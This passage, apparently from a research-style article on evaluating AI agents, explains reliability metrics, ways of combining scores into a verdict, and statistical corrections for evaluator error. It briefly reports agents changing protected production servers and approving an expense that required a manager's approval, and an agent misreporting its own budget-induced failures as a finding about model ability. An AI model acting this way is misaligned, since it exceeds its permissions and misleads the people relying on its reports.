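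Real agents differ in the same way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the final database. These are four of the models:

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
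| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra resembles agent A and Kimi-K3 resembles agent B. GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than GPT-5.4, but the number of tasks it passes in every run is far higher.

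For three of these models, pass^20 is higher than the share of tasks always passed, because it is calculated with the shortcut. GPT-5.4 always passed 25.2% of tasks, and Kimi-K3 13.4%. Li, Ko and colleagues also counted system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. A perfect agent that lost 1% of its runs to such errors would have a pass^20 of 82%, so some of the differences may come from the service rather than the model.

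### More runs can't replace more tasks

Twenty runs on each of 20 tasks produce 400 verdicts, but they carry much less information than one run on each of 400 tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as:

(τ² + σ²/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and σ² is the average random variation between runs of one task. More runs per task reduce only the contribution of σ². In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make small differences between agents look real.

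This matters when the tasks stand in for a wider range of requests. If the question is only how well an agent does on those 20 tasks, more runs are enough.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail, and safety is whether it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

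| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all pass or all fail | Specification check |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions | Trace |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take the actions in the same order | Trace |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary | Trace |
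| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy | Specification check |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change | Specification check |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the request has different wording | Specification check |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | Agent's own rating, specification check |
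| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than failures (AUROC) | Agent's own rating, specification check |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result | Agent's own rating, specification check |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a violation | LLM judge |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are in runs that contain any | LLM judge |

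All twelve metrics range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when the requests are reworded, prompt robustness is 0.75. Discrimination has its own metric because a perfectly calibrated agent's confidence may not show which tasks it got wrong. For instance, an agent that is 70% confident about every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures.

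A bad agent can score well on some of these metrics. An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1, and one whose success rate is 17% under all conditions has perfect robustness.

Errors in each layer also carry over into the profile. Wrong gold answers, for example, can lower an agent's accuracy while raising its consistency. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which did no better than guessing when Advani asked it to spot false success in τ²-bench transcripts. Scoring safety is a different task, but that result is a reason to check GPT-4o's safety scores against human judgments.

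The severity scale also makes violations look milder than the judge rated them. GPT-4o scores each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions define 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as one example. Rabanser and colleagues convert scores above 5.5 and up to 8 to "medium", which has half the weight of "high", and count only scores above 8 as "high". Their finding that high-severity violations are rare therefore leaves out some errors that are high under the judge's instructions.

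### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues ran their 15 models five times on each of the 26 tasks in the cleaned τ-bench airline set and each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. GAIA questions require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, but small differences in rounding and server load can still change the result.

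They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- Software made 20% of tool and API calls run into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Tools returned the same information in a different format, so that `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.

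### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show uneven progress between two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
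|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Order of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Fault robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm severity | 0.375 | 0.400 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.034. Part of this lag comes from how consistency is measured. If an agent that always failed a task now passes it four times out of five, its success rate on that task rises from 0 to 80%, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. An agent can therefore become less consistent for a while even though it is serving customers better.

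Averaged over the two benchmarks, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 71.1% and 0.71 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, but the smaller models' frequent failures may also explain part of it.

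Progress on the other metrics was also uneven. Calibration and safety improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation on τ-bench.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but vary their order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents usually called the same tools in the same order (a score of 0.87) but varied the arguments more (0.69). When the order was stable, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% when it wasn't. A live service could measure how stable the order is without reference answers. But easy tasks may produce both a stable order and correct results, so a stable order doesn't prove that the agent chose a good one. Arguments can matter too,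 as when an agent sends a customer $200 instead of $50.

### Good with faults, worse with rewording

Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, while prompt robustness varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since the agents seemed to cope better with broken tools than with reworded prompts.

However, the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail in 10.5% of cases, and only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. In a run with ten calls, the agent has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing any fault. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a tool that stays broken.

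The rewording test has the opposite problem, because a rewrite can change the task. One question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite named Paris instead, which removed most of the reasoning. Other rewrites could make a task harder or drop a detail. The software removed formatting errors and very short rewrites, but Rabanser and colleagues don't report having people check that the meaning stayed the same. The differences between models are still informative, since some performed much better on the rewrites than others.

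Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has a limited set of tools, so a slight misreading may still lead to the right tool call. On the open web, which GAIA agents search, the same misreading can send the agent to the wrong sites and affect every later step.

### Updates to the results

The newest models on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in late November 2026. All three were released in April or May. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench for that model, so a single reliability figure would hide a large difference between kinds of task.

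The dashboard also lists two corrections. One replaced an early outcome-consistency formula that gave a score of 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so four passes out of five counted the same as three. The new formula gives four passes 0.36 and three passes 0.04. It still can't identify an agent like B from five runs, because five runs can't split evenly. An agent that passes every task half the time would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

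The other correction was to GAIA, where agents could open a file that contained the answer, find the benchmark's name in file paths, or look up the answers on websites that host copies of GAIA. The researchers prevented all three. They also added a missing software component, without which every task with an Excel file had failed.

The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy may not hold for newer models. In tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, all 20 runs gave the same result on 75% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4. The tasks and the measure differ from those behind the earlier conclusion, but the gap between the newer models and GPT-5.4 is large.

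### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy needs no separate test of reliability, because it is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from that level. Accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency only when it is close to 100%. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with an average accuracy of a must score at least (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy, that minimum is 0.96. At 80%, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone doesn't show how consistent the agent is.

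A more capable model can still be much more consistent across runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the causes of software failures. The share of cases solved in at least one of three runs was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Training can have a similar effect. Milletarì and Kundu found that further training of Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks raised its accuracy but barely changed its pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts. The model mainly became more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

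Capability and reliability often improve together, but a more accurate model can also be less repeatable, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra show. High accuracy on the original wording also doesn't show how accurate the model will be when a customer phrases the request differently.

A different objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't much use, and an agent that always follows the same path may not find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out the metrics that don't suit their purpose. The objection applies mainly to the paths an agent takes, since few people would want its success to be a matter of luck. Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run passes, so a tool that produces different but useful ideas every time would still score 1.

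### What the scheme leaves out

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say their metrics don't provide this probability, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent or what range of requests it will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, examine what it would take to get closer to estimating it.

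They add two dimensions, recoverability and governability. Recoverability covers whether people or software can detect a failure, stop it and undo the damage, and how long that takes. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, it matters a lot whether the airline finds out in a minute or a month. Governability covers whether people can audit and restrict what the agent does over time, for example by making it delete stored information.

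Ordinary tests may never trigger an agent's rare but severe failures. Pan and colleagues expect most agent failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic, which makes an average severity misleading. Suppose an agent makes no severe error in 130 runs, or five attempts at each of 26 tasks. Even if the runs were independent, its true rate of severe errors could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Repeated runs of the same few tasks provide even weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which deliberately creates dangerous conditions such as corrupted memory, hidden instructions or access to the wrong tools.

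Counts of failures in real use also need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Zoox's cars left autonomous mode about seven times as often per mile as Waymo's, although Waymo had the higher total (224 times against 58) because its cars drove much further. For agents, exposure could be measured in hours of work or tool calls. Lists of agent incidents rarely include either, so most can't show how often agents fail.

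Evidence of reliability can also go out of date. A new model, prompt or tool can change how the agent behaves, so Pan and colleagues want evaluators to retest the affected parts after each change.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) turns some of these ideas into a reporting scheme. It adopts the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues and adds measures of how often the agent recovers, how long it takes to return to safety, and how often controls block a forbidden action. Evaluators set a minimum for acceptable results before the runs begin and report the metrics separately instead of merging them into one score.

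## Which rule should turn many scores into one verdict?

Deciding whether an airline should let an agent handle its bookings requires turning separate scores into a yes or a no. The rule used to do this can matter as much as the scores. Rules differ mainly in whether a good score can make up for a bad one.

### Six ways to combine scores

Take n scores, s_1 to s_n, each between 0 and 1, with weights w_1 to w_n that add up to 1.

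| Rule | Formula | Can a good score make up for a bad one? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w_1 × s_1 + … + w_n × s_n | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | s_1^w_1 × … × s_n^w_n | Partly, but never for a zero |
| Minimum | The lowest of s_1, …, s_n | No |
| Veto | Fail if the agent broke any hard rule; otherwise apply another rule | Not for a broken hard rule |
| Majority vote | Pass if more than half of the scores reach a pass mark | Yes, if enough other scores pass |
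| Profile | Report s_1, …, s_n separately | The reader decides |

With a weighted average, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. If the weights are equal, an agent that loses 10 points on policy compliance can recover them by gaining 10 points on politeness. That is reasonable when both scores test the same skill, but few airlines would accept a forbidden cancellation because the agent was polite.

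The geometric mean penalises uneven scores. With equal weights, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index from an average to a geometric mean in 2010, so that a good result in one dimension, such as income, could no longer fully make up for a poor one in another, such as health.

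The plain product multiplies the scores without weights and suits independent steps that must all succeed. It shrinks as the list of scores gets longer, so five scores of 0.9 give 0.59.

Using the lowest score as the verdict treats a system as only as good as its weakest part. The other scores have no effect, so an agent with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 ties with one that has 0.5, 1 and 1. A veto is narrower because it applies only to breaches listed in advance as inexcusable. If an agent commits none of them, evaluators still need another rule to decide whether its work is good enough.

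Majority voting suits several judges that answer the same question. It works badly when each score measures something different, since passes for speed, cost and tone would outvote a fail for authorisation.

If every score is pass or fail, multiplying the scores, taking their minimum and letting any failure veto the run all give the same verdict. The run passes only if everything passes. The official τ²-bench airline score works this way because it multiplies the database check by the communication check.

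### The same scores under each rule

Akshathala and colleagues give no rule for an overall result, so their cloud-operations runs are a convenient test. These are five of the scores for each scenario, in percent:

| Score | Cost | Storage | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Tool sequence | 100 | 33 | 53 |
| Policy adherence | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Memory F1 | 31 | 18 | 51 |
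| LLM judge, overall | 72 | 85 | 100 |

The rules give these results, with equal weights where a rule needs them:

| Rule | Cost | Storage | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47 | 67 | 47 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Majority vote, pass mark of 50 | Fail (2 of 5) | Pass (3 of 5) | Pass (3 of 5) |
| Veto on changing protected servers | No breach | No breach | Fail |

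The cost and slowdown runs have the same average score, even though the agent in the cost scenario stopped to ask for permission before shutting down any servers. In the slowdown scenario, the agents changed protected production servers, averaging two breaches per run.

The minimum and the geometric mean don't separate them either. Both give 0 to the cost runs because the agent completed none of them, and 0 to the slowdown runs because the agents never looked up the policy before acting. The majority vote separates them, but in the wrong direction. It passes the slowdown runs, though two of their five scores, 53 and 51, are barely above the pass mark. With a pass mark of 55, only one of the five scores would pass.

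Only the veto fails the slowdown runs because of what the agents did to the servers. It does not show whether the other two agents did well. Nobody gave the cost agent the permission it asked for, so the fairest verdict on its runs is "undecided". The storage agent changed no protected servers, but it never looked up dependencies before acting. If the company also makes that look-up a hard rule, the storage runs fail too.

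The three scenarios are different tasks with only three runs each, so these results illustrate the rules and don't rank the agents.

### Weights that nobody chose

Choosing which measures to include is a way of weighting them, even when the included measures get equal weights. Suppose an evaluator replaces policy adherence with the share of runs in which the agent looked up dependencies. That share was 100% for cost, 0% for storage and 67% for the slowdown. The averages become 61, 47 and 61, and the storage runs fall from first place to last.

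Overlapping measures can also count the same thing twice. The LLM judge's overall score reflects completion and memory, which already have their own scores. An agent that finishes its tasks therefore scores higher on two of the five measures.

Different units cause another problem. Ten points of memory F1 and ten points of task completion aren't worth the same, and the judge's scores range only from 72 to 100, while completion ranges from 0 to 100. A common remedy is min-max normalisation, which stretches every measure over the same range:

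(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Normalising the five original measures gives averages of 34 for cost, 49 for storage and 53 for the slowdown. The slowdown runs, in which agents changed protected servers, now come first. Normalisation gives the judge's 28-point range the same weight as the difference between completing every run and completing none, and the judge scored the slowdown runs highest.

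The result also depends on which other agents are in the comparison. If a fourth agent had a judge score of 0 and middling scores on the other measures, the range of judge scores would widen to 100 points. The storage runs would then rise to 57 and overtake the slowdown runs, although neither agent's work had changed.

The choice of fields in a benchmark has a similar effect. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, and criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering.

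Their choice makes sense for tracking progress at the frontier. But they deliberately left out government and real estate, which gives those fields a weight of zero, so the ranking is a poor guide for a housing agency.

### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues combine most of their twelve reliability metrics with simple averages:

- Consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resources) / 3
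- Predictability = Brier score
- Robustness = (faults + environment + prompt) / 3
- Overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

"Trajectory" averages two metrics, one for the mix of actions and one for their order. Averaging them first prevents the agent's path from counting twice as much as its outcome.

These equations give the metrics different weights. The Brier score, which compares the agent's stated confidence with its results, makes up a third of overall reliability. Outcome consistency makes up a ninth, and the order of actions an eighteenth. An agent that improves its Brier score by 0.1 can therefore lose 0.3 on outcome consistency and keep the same overall score. Rabanser and colleagues present equal weighting as a default and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their purpose.

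Safety has its own score, which doesn't enter the overall average:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Here 1 − compliance is the share of tasks with a violation, and 1 − harm severity is the average severity of those violations, because the harm-severity metric is higher when violations are milder. The airline figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give safety scores of 0.968 and 0.962.

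Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because the worst harms are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have only a slightly lower average score. They want to treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

A separate score solves only part of this problem, because the safety formula is itself an average over violations. Suppose one agent causes the most severe kind of harm, with a severity of 1, in 1% of tasks. Another commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. The scores are:

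1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

Four minor violations count the same as one severe one on this scale, so both agents would pass or both would fail, whatever the minimum safety score. An airline that would tolerate a few clumsy replies but not a leak of passengers' data needs a separate limit on severe violations.

To confirm a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the airline would need about 300 independent runs without a single severe case.

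### All criteria, or all but one?

Even when every check returns only pass or fail, someone has to decide how many failures to allow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on routine office work in simulated companies. Each of the 65 tasks comes with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and code checks the final state of the files, emails, calendars and other records.

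The tasks have 824 criteria, or about 13 each. Of these, 592 check that the agent did something required, and 232 check that it avoided something prohibited. In one task, an agent has to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events. The final calendar must have exactly 286, so an agent that adds a fourth meeting fails.

Under the strict rule, a run passes only if it meets every criterion. Panavas and colleagues also report results under a lenient rule that allows one failed criterion. The lenient figures below are approximate, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

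| Agent | No failed criterion | At most one | Share of strict failures with only one failed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 21.9% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 32% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default effort | 18.9% | 41% | 27% |

Allowing one failed criterion roughly doubles the results for Opus 4.8 and changes the ranking. At its default setting, Opus 4.8 is 2.6 points behind GPT-5.5 under the strict rule but about 9 points ahead under the lenient one. When GPT-5.5 failed, it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to miss several criteria. By July 2026, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 36.2% under the strict rule.

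Panavas and colleagues defend strict grading because the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval. In one finance task, the handbook required a manager's approval for items above $5,000. An Opus 4.8 agent cleared a $7,500 expense that the same analyst had incurred and approved. The agent had looked up the analyst's role but then mistook the analyst for the finance controller. The lenient rule would pass a run if this were the agent's only mistake.

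Strict grading has a weakness too, because the result depends on how many criteria the author writes. If an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 86% of tasks with three criteria, the fewest in the benchmark, but only 25% of tasks with 27, the most. Splitting one requirement into two can make a task look harder without changing what the agent has to do.

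The gap between partial and complete success can be even wider. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week office projects from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on individual criteria but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Both figures are useful, but only the 3% figure indicates roughly how often someone could use the work without correcting it.

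Strict and lenient grading are both flawed because they treat a missing spreadsheet column and an unauthorised dismissal as equal failures. One compromise is to fail any run that includes a prohibited action, but allow one failure among the required outputs. This is still too crude for this benchmark, where an unnecessary but harmless calendar entry also counts as prohibited. Whoever writes each criterion would have to mark whether breaking it is serious enough to fail the run.

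### Comparing an index with hand-graded work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for comparing models over time. It also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. People grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In October 2026, the two methods gave similar results for the leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the index scores, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give the hand-graded ones:

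| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 166 | 164 |
| Index for software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's work tasks, graded by hand | 65% | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra leads on the overall index but trails in software engineering. Its record score in mathematics makes up the difference in the index, but that score is of little use to a company that wants a coding agent.

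A model can also top the index without doing good enough work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a test of those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest index scores.

This may be partly because benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. Hong and colleagues make this point and add that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. They found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment. A model that is strong in the areas an index covers could therefore do worse on everyday research work.

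The hand-graded result covers a small set of tasks at one organisation, and another employer might get a different result. But for deciding whether a model can do Epoch's work, it is much more direct evidence than the index.

The hand-graded percentages are also averages, so they have the same weakness as other averages. Hong and colleagues explain that a task is ready to automate only when the model meets 100% of the criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in their test. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that good marks for the rest of the experiment don't correct.

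An average across tasks can also hide a task that is ready to automate. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A company that waited for the average to reach 100% would miss such opportunities.

### When one number is worth having

The argument for a single number is that a company has to choose one agent or none, so it will combine the scores somehow, even if nobody writes down a formula. If the weights are informal, the company can shift them to suit whichever agent it already prefers. A published formula lets other people see the weights, object to them and try different ones.

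A single scale also makes it easier to compare many models and follow their progress. With twelve separate metrics, each developer can advertise the one on which its model leads. These are good reasons to publish an average, as long as evaluators don't also rely on it to decide whether an agent is safe to use.

For most deployment decisions, it makes sense to apply the vetoes first and use an average only to compare the remaining agents. The vetoes should be few, because a veto on every written rule would treat a minor formatting error the same as a skipped identity check. The evaluator should also publish the separate scores, so that a hospital and an airline can weight them differently.

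The evaluator should also apply the vetoes to each run before averaging. Suppose an agent completes its task in half of its runs and follows the policy in half. Half of its work is acceptable if these are the same runs, but none of it is if they are different runs. Both averages are 50% in either case, so taking the lower one would not reveal the difference.

If one agent scores at least as well as another on every remaining measure, it can't rank below the other under any weighted average, a geometric mean or a minimum. Otherwise, the evaluator can try several reasonable sets of weights and see whether the order changes. With the cloud-operations scores, doubling the weight on policy adherence puts the cost runs about 5 points ahead of the slowdown runs, while doubling the weight on the LLM judge puts them about 5 points behind.

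## How do the evaluators' own errors carry into the combined verdict?

A veto works only if the evaluator detects the breach, and errors in any score carry into an average. Medical screening tests also make errors, missing some sick people and raising false alarms about some healthy ones. The statistics used for those tests also work for agent evaluators, once someone has measured how often each evaluator passes bad runs and fails good ones.

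### What one verdict is worth

Both error rates come from the human labels in Im. By those labels, 43.2% of the customer-service runs were bad and 56.8% were good. The last two columns below show how often each evaluator's verdict is right, calculated using these shares.

| Evaluator | Bad runs it fails | Good runs it fails | Share of its passes that are good | Share of its fails that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
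| Native scoring | 84% | 20% | 87% | 76% |
| Boundary evaluator | 50% | 3% | 72% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 70% | 23% | 77% | 70% |
| gpt-4.1-mini judge | 8% | 3% | 58% | 65% |

Native scoring is the benchmark's specification check. The boundary evaluator checks only whether the agent changed data when the task called for a change. Neither judge had the policy.

A pass from the gpt-4.1-mini judge is almost worthless as evidence, because it raises the chance that a run is good only from 57% to 58%. The most trustworthy verdict in the table is a fail from the boundary evaluator, even though that evaluator misses half of the bad runs.

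A fail is less likely to be correct when bad runs are rare, as with alarms about rare attacks. If only 5% of a service's runs were bad and the boundary evaluator kept the same error rates, 44% of its fails would be correct.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be the true share of good runs, d the share of bad runs that an evaluator fails, and f the share of good runs that it fails. Its pass rate p combines the good runs it passes with the bad runs it passes:

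p = θ × (1 − f) + (1 − θ) × (1 − d)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − (1 − d)) / (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen (1978) proposed this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* to estimate how common a disease is. The denominator, d − f, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that fails good and bad runs equally often. Dividing by J turns an error of one percentage point in p into an error of 1/J percentage points in θ.

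The table shows the correction applied to all 2,160 runs with unrounded error rates. The boundary evaluator's pass rate follows from Im's counts of how the verdicts overlapped.

| Evaluator | Pass rate | J | Effect of a one-point error | Corrected rate | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 53.4% | 0.64 | 1.6 points | 58% | ±11 points |
| Boundary evaluator | 77.2% | 0.47 | 2.1 points | 58% | ±14 points |
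| gpt-4.1-mini judge | 95.6% | 0.04 | 22 points | 73% | ±83 points |

The first two evaluators have very different pass rates but the same corrected rate, so the method works for them. The judge's corrected rate is useless because it is too sensitive to small differences in the pass rate. The judge passed 95.6% of all the runs and 94.9% of the labelled sample after weighting, and that 0.7-point difference is enough to move the corrected rate from 57% to 73%.

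The margins come from a formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend in a slightly adjusted form. If the evaluator scores n runs and people label m_bad bad runs and m_good good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × d(1 − d)/m_bad + θ² × f(1 − f)/m_good] / J²

Scoring more runs with the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human-labeled runs, here 52 bad and 68 good. Anthropic advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to fewer hand-graded ones. That helps when the grader is accurate, but a million more verdicts from this judge would barely narrow the margin of error.

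These margins are calculated as if the labelled runs were a simple random sample and every run were independent. Neither is true of Im's data, which has 24 runs of each task, so the real margins are probably wider.

### Using human labels well

Labelling 120 random runs by hand and ignoring the automatic evaluators would give a margin of about ±9 points, which is narrower than the margin on any corrected rate in the table. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right about 85% of the time on each (a J of 0.71) just to match the human labels. That threshold applies only when half of the answers are good.

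None of the seven judges placed on this scale met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

A different method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For a pass rate, the version known as PPI++ is:

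estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 200 random runs and call 60% good. A judge passes 70% of those 200 but 73% of all 10,000 runs, which suggests the sample was slightly harder than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate rises by that 3-point difference, to 63%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero for a judge that can't tell good runs from bad ones, and the estimate stays close to the human result of 60%.

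This makes prediction-powered inference safer with a weak judge, but the labelled sample has to resemble the runs being evaluated. Suppose an airline labels a sample in which 50% of runs are good, then an update raises the true rate to 80%. Its judge fails 70% of bad runs and 10% of good ones both before and after the update, so the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 78%. With λ = 1 and the old sample, prediction-powered inference adds that 18-point rise to the original 50% and gives 68%. Rogan and Gladen's correction gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%, the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, although labelling some new runs would also solve the problem.

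Their argument assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and those can change when the agent does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Take two invented agents and a judge that fails 10% of good runs by either:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good runs | 70% | 60% |
| Bad runs that the judge fails | 60% | 20% |
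| Judge's pass rate | 75% | 86% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 92% |

Agent B is worse than agent A, but its failures are harder to detect, perhaps because it ends them with a confident message. Its uncorrected pass rate is 11 points higher than A's. Correcting both agents' pass rates with the error rates measured on A doubles this false lead to 22 points, because the correction divides the difference by J, which is 0.5.

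Fiedler found large differences of this kind with real models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J separately for each model, with a confidence interval. As a result, reusing old labels saves much less than expected.

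### Fail if either fails, or only if both do

An evaluator can combine two checks by failing a run if either check fails it, which gives each a veto, or only if both do. The results depend on how far the errors overlap, but the separate rates set limits. If the checks catch shares d_1 and d_2 of the bad runs:

- failing a run if either check fails it catches at least the larger of d_1 and d_2, and at most d_1 + d_2 (or 100%, if the sum is higher);
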